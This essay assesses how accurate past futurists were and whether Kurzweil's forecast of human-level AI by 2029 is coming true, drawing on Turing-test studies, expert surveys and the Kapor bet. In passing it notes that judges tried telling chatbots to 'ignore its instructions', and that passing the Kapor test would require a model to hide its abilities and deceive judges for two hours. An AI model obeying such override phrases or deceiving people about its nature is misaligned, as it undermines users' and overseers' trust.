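Dixon's mistakes show how a forecaster can get a trend right and its consequences wrong. He correctly expected phone lines to become much cheaper and concluded that by 2005 most households in rich countries would have several numbers, but people had little use for extra lines. Some of his correct predictions also misjudged the timing or the cause. He predicted that digital cameras would rival film by 2020, which Luu marked correct as written, although it happened many years earlier. He was also right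 that software would always have bugs, but he thought this was because programmers would keep having to rewrite it for new chips. Such rewriting causes hardly any bugs.

Toffler told readers to imagine "probably" before every "will" in his book, and he made few predictions that anyone could check. Luu thinks Toffler was remarkably prone to picking trends that were about to stop. One was the speed of travel, which had risen from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 800 by 1958 and then to 18,000 in orbit. Airliners today fly no faster than they did when he was writing. He also expected people to colonise the ocean "long before" 2000.

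For *Megatrends*, Naisbitt studied more than two million articles in local newspapers. He reasoned that a paper has a fixed amount of space for news, so a new concern has to push out an old one. He concluded, for example, that new information technologies would first do old industrial tasks and then give rise to new activities. That is too vague to mark right or wrong. Luu found only one checkable prediction, about the price of a home computer in 2000, and it was wrong. He still thought *Megatrends* gave a better general sense of the future than most of the other books. A percentage score penalises authors who make specific predictions, because vague ones can't be shown to be wrong.

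Pessimists seem to have done no better, though Luu looked at them only briefly. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. When that didn't happen, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

Since every futurist on the list did badly, Luu needed some successful forecasters to compare them with. He admits that he picked these from memory, which could introduce several biases. For example, if hundreds of programmers write down predictions, a few will do well by luck, and those are the ones people remember. Luu replies that Yegge, one of his picks, stayed accurate after Luu first noticed him and was often right for the reasons he gave. But with only nine predictions, Yegge's true success rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 80 percent. Most of his predictions also covered only the next five to ten years in his own line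 of work.

The Microsoft memos are more impressive. They correctly predicted that the web browser would become a platform for other software and matter more than any operating system. Yet Steve Ballmer, who later ran Microsoft with equally good information, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

### Three science fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Muehlhauser also worked, wanted to test people whom nobody had chosen for their accuracy. He searched online for the "Big Three" of science fiction, got Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and commissioned a small consultancy, Arb Research, to grade predictions from their non-fiction. Karnofsky (2022) reports in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three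 writers' published non-fiction.

The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky left ambiguous cases and near misses out of his percentages. The second percentage column shows the results if all of them are counted as wrong.

| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's score | If unclear cases count as wrong | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
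| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% |

Some predictions were strikingly accurate. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read books. That same year Clarke predicted that within perhaps fifty years a person could do business from Bali as easily as from London. But Clarke also expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983, and Asimov thought that ground vehicles would increasingly hover a foot or two off the road. Heinlein contradicted himself, predicting in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold and in another that they would have conquered it.

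Karnofsky was impressed that Asimov got about half of his less obvious predictions right. Arb's graders rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5, and the last column of the table covers those rated 4 or 5. Asimov's and Clarke's difficult predictions came true slightly more often than their predictions as a whole, although difficult predictions should fail more often. The numbers are small, and the ratings may be unreliable because the graders had to guess what had seemed obvious half a century earlier. Gavin Leech, who worked on the project, says he often smirked at a claim and then realised that it had come true under another name.

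The grades seem fairly reproducible. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model find and grade the predictions in one of Asimov's articles. The model gave the same grade as Arb to seven of the ten predictions that both graded, and was generally harsher. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022), Arb judged that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

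### Is that record "fine"?

Karnofsky has argued that AI could make this the most important century in human history. People often object that nobody can predict the distant future, so he looked at whether past attempts had been hopeless and concluded that they had been fine. Luu thinks they were bad, and that Karnofsky read the evidence too favorably to suit his case.

Part of the dispute is about which predictions count. Luu counts near misses as wrong, as he did for Kurzweil, and refuses to grade statements that something "may well" happen. He objects that Arb marked as right a passage of mostly questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting. He also objects that Arb gave credit for predicting that existing trends, such as growing concern about pollution, would continue.

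Even so, Luu accepts that the three writers would score well above the futurists he graded. If every unclear case counts as wrong, as in the table, they score 28 to 40 percent, compared with Dixon's 10. But Arb itself described most of the predictions as very vague, and almost none gave a measurable level that a technology would reach by a particular year. Dixon often gave a year, which made it easier to prove him wrong.

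Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about what success rate would be good. Karnofsky says he has no benchmark and asks readers to judge how hard the predictions were. He notices that people often get 40 to 50 percent of their interesting predictions right, as Kahn and Wiener did. He thinks these forecasters were too confident but still knew something about the future. Luu gives much less credit for a safe prediction, or for one that came true for a different reason than the forecaster gave.

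The existing data can't show whether these futurists did better than chance, because their scores, like Kurzweil's, have no chance rate to compare them with. Muehlhauser (2019) points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that Philip Tetlock's questions did have one. If a question asks whether a country's borders will expand, contract or stay the same, random guessing is right a third of the time. A success rate near half may mean only that an author made about as many safe predictions as wild ones.

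The practical disagreement is about AI forecasts. Karnofsky thinks that the science fiction writers mostly guessed without preparation, while today's forecasters survey hundreds of researchers, spend thousands of hours on reports and practise giving accurate probabilities, so he expects today's forecasters to do better. Even if they do only as well as Asimov, he argues, that is enough reason to take seriously the possibility that AI will transform this century.

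Luu replies that careful methods can't make up for a calculation that depends on a guess. His example is the Bio Anchors model, which Karnofsky cites for a roughly 80 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100. (Transformative AI would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.) Luu writes that the model's answer ranges from 34 to 88 percent depending on how far the price of computing falls after 2025, and that the person who estimated this fall wasn't a deep expert on chips. He would trust an open guess at least as much as the model.

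This is a good objection to the figure of 80 percent, but Karnofsky's argument needs only a chance too large to ignore. Luu himself says that 10, 50 or 80 percent by 2100 would all sound plausible to him. Karnofsky's weaker step is to go from an author's average to a particular forecast, because the success rate for a mixed list is weak evidence about the chance that one bold claim on it is true. Heinlein was right about a third of the time overall but on only one of 17 difficult predictions, and Kahn and Wiener's accuracy depended heavily on the subject.

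### What better forecasters do

Luu attributes success mainly to deep knowledge of one field. A former Microsoft employee recalls that Gates had written notes on every page of a long specification he received about a day before a meeting. Luu says good information also helps. In 2012, by his account, several people at Google independently wanted the company to bet heavily on deep learning, the kind of AI behind today's systems, because its importance looked obvious from inside the company.

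Tetlock's research gives a more mixed picture of expertise. The Long Now Foundation summarises his 2005 book as reporting that political pundits predicted no better than a "dart-throwing chimp". In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to borders. Expertise may help more where events follow a known path. A country that wants a bomb has to take certain technical steps, which a specialist can recognise, while a border may move because a government suddenly collapses.

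Good forecasters also study their mistakes. When Yegge reviewed his old predictions, he marked himself more harshly than Luu had, and the Microsoft memos discuss the company's own failures. Kurzweil and Ehrlich mostly defended what they had written. The pattern is plausible, but an author who writes about the next 30 years may get only one chance in a career to learn what went wrong, while someone who forecasts next month's events can do so dozens of times a year.

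Luu and Tetlock both found that people who apply one big idea to everything predict badly. Toffler's idea was acceleration, Kaku's was quantum physics, and Dixon's was a sharp break in people's thinking in the year 2000. Luu had written nearly all of his assessment before he read Tetlock's book, so their agreement is better evidence than if he had set out to confirm Tetlock's finding.

But relying on one big idea can work well in some fields. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers succeeded because a single trend continued for decades. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) likewise found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, but could not determine why from its data.

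Futurists also have little reason to be accurate. Luu points out that an author who makes 500 predictions and gets 4 percent right has 20 successes to advertise, and few readers will check the other 480. Muehlhauser found that even the best-known formal long-range forecasting projects seem never to have checked how accurate their forecasts were.

Bets and tournaments penalize mistakes, but they can also reward caution. Caplan usually wins by waiting for someone to make an extreme claim and betting against it. This exposes exaggeration well, but it would rarely give early warning of a large change. Readers who want such warnings have to accept some false alarms and need to know how often an author has raised them.

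### Months or decades?

The best evidence that forecasting is a skill comes from a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, in which Tetlock's Good Judgment Project took part. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) says that most "superforecasters" earned the name by finishing in the top 2 percent for accuracy in one year of the tournament. They kept doing well in later years, which is hard to explain by luck. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the best forecasters were more intelligent, more open-minded and more knowledgeable about politics than the others. They also benefited from training in probability and from working in teams, and they spent more time thinking about and revising their forecasts.

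Most of those forecasts, however, covered only the next one to six months. Tetlock has written that there is no evidence anyone can predict politics or economics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". People often cite his 2005 study for the claim that experts' accuracy falls towards chance after five years. When Muehlhauser checked the figures, he found a smaller decline than he had expected, and hardly any of the ten-year forecasts had come due. Tetlock and colleagues later examined forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, but they chose subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance.

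Technology may be easier to predict than politics over long periods. Luu thinks that someone in 1980 could reasonably have guessed that computers would keep getting smaller and faster, but that the Arab Spring of 2011 depended on a series of coincidences. Fye and colleagues found that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. They also found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, so Kurzweil's tendency to give dates that are too early isn't typical of technology forecasting.

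## The forecast of human-level AI by 2029

In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and he gave the same date in 2005 and 2024. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil's dates are usually too early, but many people who once dismissed this one now consider it reasonable.

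Kurzweil has kept the 2029 date but broadened his claim about what AI will be able to do by then. In Penguin Random House's sample of *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he writes that a machine that passes a valid Turing test has mastered human language and common sense. On Science Friday the same year, he said that his 1999 prediction had also covered AGI, "where basically a computer can do anything a human can do". According to JD Supra, a site for legal articles, AGI in his book means matching the highest human level in every field, which no single person could do.

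### How he got the date

Kurzweil, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and in later talks and books, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The human brain performs about 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.
2. The most advanced computers of the late 1990s were about a million times simpler than the brain, and computers were doubling in speed every year. Closing a million-fold gap takes 20 doublings, so they would match the brain by about 2020.
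3. Hardware alone gives only a very fast calculator. Engineers would find the right software by scanning the brain and copying its methods.
4. Brain scanning was also improving exponentially, so the software would be ready by 2029.

As with his other dates, even a large error in the hardware estimate would cause only a modest delay. The software steps are much weaker. In a talk that Edge published as *The Singularity*, Kurzweil accepted that they were more controversial, but answered that knowledge of the brain was growing exponentially too. AI Impacts notes, however, that he never compared progress in software with progress in hardware or measured it in years. A growth rate gives a date only if we also know how much growth is needed. If understanding of the brain doubles every year, a thousandfold increase takes ten years and a billionfold increase takes thirty.

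### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. *Bet 1*, by Kapor and Kurzweil, lists the stakes as $20,000. The money will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to Kurzweil's foundation if Kurzweil wins.

Turing never said how long the test should last or how skilled the judges should be, so the two men wrote their own rules, which Kurzweil (2002) sets out in *A wager on the Turing test*. Three judges each interview one computer and three people, spending two hours on each. Each judge then ranks the four candidates from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must also equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

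Even a perfect imitation of a person would pass the ranking part of the test only somewhat more than half the time. If the judges couldn't tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, two of the four would always meet the condition, and a tie would sometimes allow a third to do so. A session includes at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass, which leaves a committee with a lot of discretion.

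The judges and the human candidates must be people whose intelligence no machine has enhanced. Because the definition of enhancement includes using an external computer, it would now be hard to find anyone who qualifies on a strict reading.

Neither man has won the bet yet. In 2014 some people claimed that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test. Kurzweil found it lacking and said he expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). That was to his credit, since accepting the claim would have helped his side of the bet. Forecasters think he will probably win. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, stood at 85 percent in September 2025.

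### A five-minute test

Machines have already passed a much shorter version of the Turing test. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 students and 158 paid online participants. The results come from 1,023 games. In each, a judge had five minutes to chat with a person and a machine at the same time, then had to say which was the person.

| System | How often judges took it for the human |
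|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, playing a character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, minimal instructions | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 21% |

GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. In both groups of participants, judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. ELIZA's low score shows that the judges weren't just guessing.

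A machine that nobody could distinguish from a person would score 50 percent. GPT-4.5 scored 73 percent, which means judges often noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. A judge who knew this could reverse every verdict and be right 73 percent of the time. LLaMa came closer to true imitation, at 56 percent, though its score varied from 45 percent with students to 65 percent with online participants.

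Most judges also asked easy questions, making small talk in 61 percent of games and testing knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. The most successful judges said something strange to see how the other side would react, or tried known tricks such as telling it to ignore its instructions. Judges in the Kapor bet would presumably prepare better.

They would also have far more time. The typical game lasted 4.2 minutes and had eight messages, so two hours at the same pace would allow about 230. If each message had a 1 percent chance of exposing the machine, the machine would get through eight messages undetected 92 percent of the time (0.99⁸), but through 230 only about 10 percent. The five-minute result is therefore weak evidence about the two-hour test, although models have improved a great deal since GPT-4.5.

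### What the experts expected

For most of the past 25 years, AI researchers expected human-level AI decades later than Kurzweil did. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, along with earlier surveys. Respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a stricter standard than the Turing test. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes a 2019 survey that resurveyed some participants from 2016.

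Newer forecasts use other definitions. The LEAP expert panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares LEAP's forecast with two others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the superforecasters' date.

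| Who answered | When | What they forecast | Even chance or median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2016 | Machines better at every task | 2061 |
| Some of the same researchers | 2019 | Much the same | 2076 (they had said 2062) |
| AI researchers | 2022 | Machines better at every task | 2060 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines better at every task | 2047 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | AGI, non-physical work | 2050 |
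| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AGI, non-physical work | 2047 |
| A forecaster at the AI Futures Project | April 2026 | AI that can replace an AI lab's coders | 2028 |
| *State of AI Report* | October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |

The researchers' forecast date for human-level AI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. In 2022 they gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2029, the year Kurzweil predicted. In 2023 they gave it the same chance by 2027.

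The question's wording affected the answers even more than that year of progress did. Researchers asked for the year when the chance would reach 50 percent chose one about 17 years away. Those asked for the chance in particular years gave answers that implied a wait of 34 years.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s, so Kurzweil's forecast is still earlier than most of the field's. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and even his own forecasts of progress turned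 out too low. Eighteen months is a short test, though, and a slowdown would make the cautious forecasts look better.

Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts now think superintelligent AI could come as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research. The investor Nathan Benaich also chose 2027 in his annual review, the *State of AI Report*. Lee objects that nobody will know how to score that prediction without a definition. Benaich graded his own ten predictions from the year before, marking two right, five partly right and three wrong.

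### AI at the end of 2026

In the prologue to his 1999 book, Kurzweil wrote that computers couldn't describe the objects on a crowded kitchen table, summarise a film, tie shoelaces, tell a dog from a cat or recognise humour. Current models can do all of these except tie shoelaces, which is a physical task.

In mathematics, AI systems have gone far beyond that list. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected only a few tasks to take AI more than ten years. One was solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. In November 2026, AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

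The best models also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though not reliably. In spring 2026, the LEAP panel forecast the length of the longest tasks AI could complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The starting figure was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028.

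AI also does a growing share of AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Physical work remains the largest gap. In 2023 researchers thought AI was more than ten years away from being able to install the wiring in a house, and robots still can't replace an electrician. Models also make things up, and they fail more often as tasks get longer. Running a business combines several of these difficulties. In September 2025 forecasters on Metaculus gave only a 12 percent chance that before 2030 an AI would turn $100,000 into $1 million through online retail within a few months.

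### Is the forecast coming true?

The verdict depends on which of Kurzweil's claims we judge.

| Meaning of "human-level" | December 2026 | By the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes a short chat with ordinary judges | Yes, since 2025 | Already true |
| Passes the Kapor test | Nobody has won the bet | Likely, if someone builds a machine for it |
| Beats most experts at nearly all non-physical work | Not yet | Plausible |
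| Does anything a person can do | No | Doubtful, because of physical work |

A more capable model isn't necessarily better at the Kapor test. Kurzweil points out that a machine that instantly solved any maths problem would reveal that it wasn't human. To pass, it has to hide much of what it can do, invent a life story and stick to it for two hours. AI companies have little commercial reason to train a model to deceive people that well, and good safety reasons not to, so Kurzweil could lose the bet even if the technology exists.

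The third definition is the most useful, because a machine that met it would change the economy even if it couldn't pass for a person. AI already beats most experts at some of this work, but to reach 90 percent it must also do well in many jobs where nobody has carefully tested it. At the present pace, it could improve a lot in three years.

People could also decide to slow AI development. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

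### Was he right for the right reasons?

Kurzweil was right that computing would become vastly cheaper and that AI needed cheap computing, but he was wrong to focus on what $1,000 would buy. By 2013 the fastest supercomputers could perform 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his figure for one brain, and human-level AI did not follow. By 2023, according to his latest book, a Google cloud system could perform about 1,300 times that number. A $1,000 machine still can't match his figure for the brain, but AI companies could spend billions on computing instead of waiting for one that could.

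Kurzweil also correctly favored neural networks over hand-written rules. As a student he learned from Marvin Minsky that there were two ways to automate problem-solving: the symbolic approach, in which programmers write down an expert's rules, and the connectionist approach, in which a network of simple units learns from examples. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil explains that the symbolic approach stalled because n rules have 2ⁿ − 1 combinations that could go wrong, so ten rules give 1,023 possible failures and twenty give more than a million. In 1999 he already thought neural networks could soon tell dogs from cats.

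Language models, however, learned mainly from text rather than from brain scans. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* reports that Kurzweil expected scanners to be able to capture an entire human brain by 2020 to 2025, which nobody can do yet. The summary of his chapter on 2029 says that computers "have read all available human- and machine-generated literature", but he listed this among their achievements and did not argue that reading would make them capable.

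Kurzweil's date rested partly on a premise that turned out to be false. It still had some basis, because cheap computing makes almost any method of building AI easier, including methods the forecaster hasn't thought of. But his argument doesn't explain why learning from text worked in the 2020s rather than ten years later. Shane Legg, who gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2028, had a better argument for a similar date because he also counted on growth in data.

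### The complexity brake

The best-known reply to Kurzweil came from Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves in 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* reconstructs their argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and there are three ways to get it:

- understand the brain in detail
- copy a brain without fully understanding it
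- build something equivalent from scratch

Allen and Greaves thought that all three would probably fail before 2045, mainly because of what they called the complexity brake. Kling quotes them in *The Complexity Brake* as saying that scientists who go deeper into a natural system need ever more specialised knowledge and have to keep making their theories more complicated. Progress therefore slows even if the tools improve. *Existential risk from AI* reproduces a passage in which they wrote that Kurzweil's timeline would require a "massive acceleration" in the study of every facet of the brain.

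Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain can't be as intricate as they claimed, because the genome that builds it is small. The genome has about three billion base pairs at two bits each, or 750 million bytes, and he estimated that removing the repetition would leave about 50 million. If the brain has 100 trillion connections, that is one bit for every 250,000 of them, so the genome can't specify each one. He concluded that the brain must repeat a fairly simple design many times.

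This is a good argument against the claim that evolution shaped every detail separately, but a short set of instructions can still be very hard to understand. A genome works only inside a living cell and relies heavily on that cell's chemistry, and a newborn's brain needs years of experience before it can do what an adult's can.

Allen and Greaves were probably right about neuroscience, which has not given AI developers a blueprint, but they were wrong about attempts to build AI from scratch. They thought that AI research wasn't improving exponentially and that the complexity brake would slow it too. Developers didn't need a detailed theory of intelligence to train large networks on huge amounts of text, and they still only partly understand what the networks learned.

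Allen and Greaves's argument was also risky because Kurzweil needed only one of the three routes to work. If the first two each had a 10 percent chance of success, the third had a 20 percent chance, and the chances were independent, at least one would succeed about 35 percent of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8).

Other informed sceptics made related mistakes. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an expert on AI and the brain at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that describing the content of an image would take another cycle of basic research, and estimated that it was at least two decades away. Google unveiled a system that could do it the next month. (Kurzweil tells this story, so he had every reason to pick a striking one.)

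Walsh's 2016 forecast was better. He expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but doubted that it would lead to runaway self-improvement, because systems that learned to recognise speech had not improved their own learning algorithms, and people had done that through hard work. This was true at the time, but the objection is weaker now that AI does part of that work.

### Does this help his other forecasts?

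Success in forecasting AI is some evidence that Kurzweil's method works for computing, but much weaker evidence that it works for medicine, where researchers can't test treatments on copies of a patient or get results overnight. Quiggin, reviewing Kurzweil's book in 2005, thought nothing from recent biotechnology compared with penicillin or the contraceptive pill. He also noted that much of what people called nanotechnology was ordinary electronics with very small parts.

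Kurzweil expected detailed brain scanning to produce human-level AI first and uploading later. AI succeeded without the scanning, but uploading still requires it, and it is already behind his schedule. Readers who trust his dates for uploading because of his record on AI are therefore relying on his forecast for brain scanning, which has failed.

Human-level AI could still help medicine indirectly by doing the research. This is the best reason to take Kurzweil's medical forecasts more seriously than his record in medicine justifies. But he now expects longevity escape velocity around 2032, about three years after human-level AI, whereas the median drug in 2025 had taken 10.5 years to develop.
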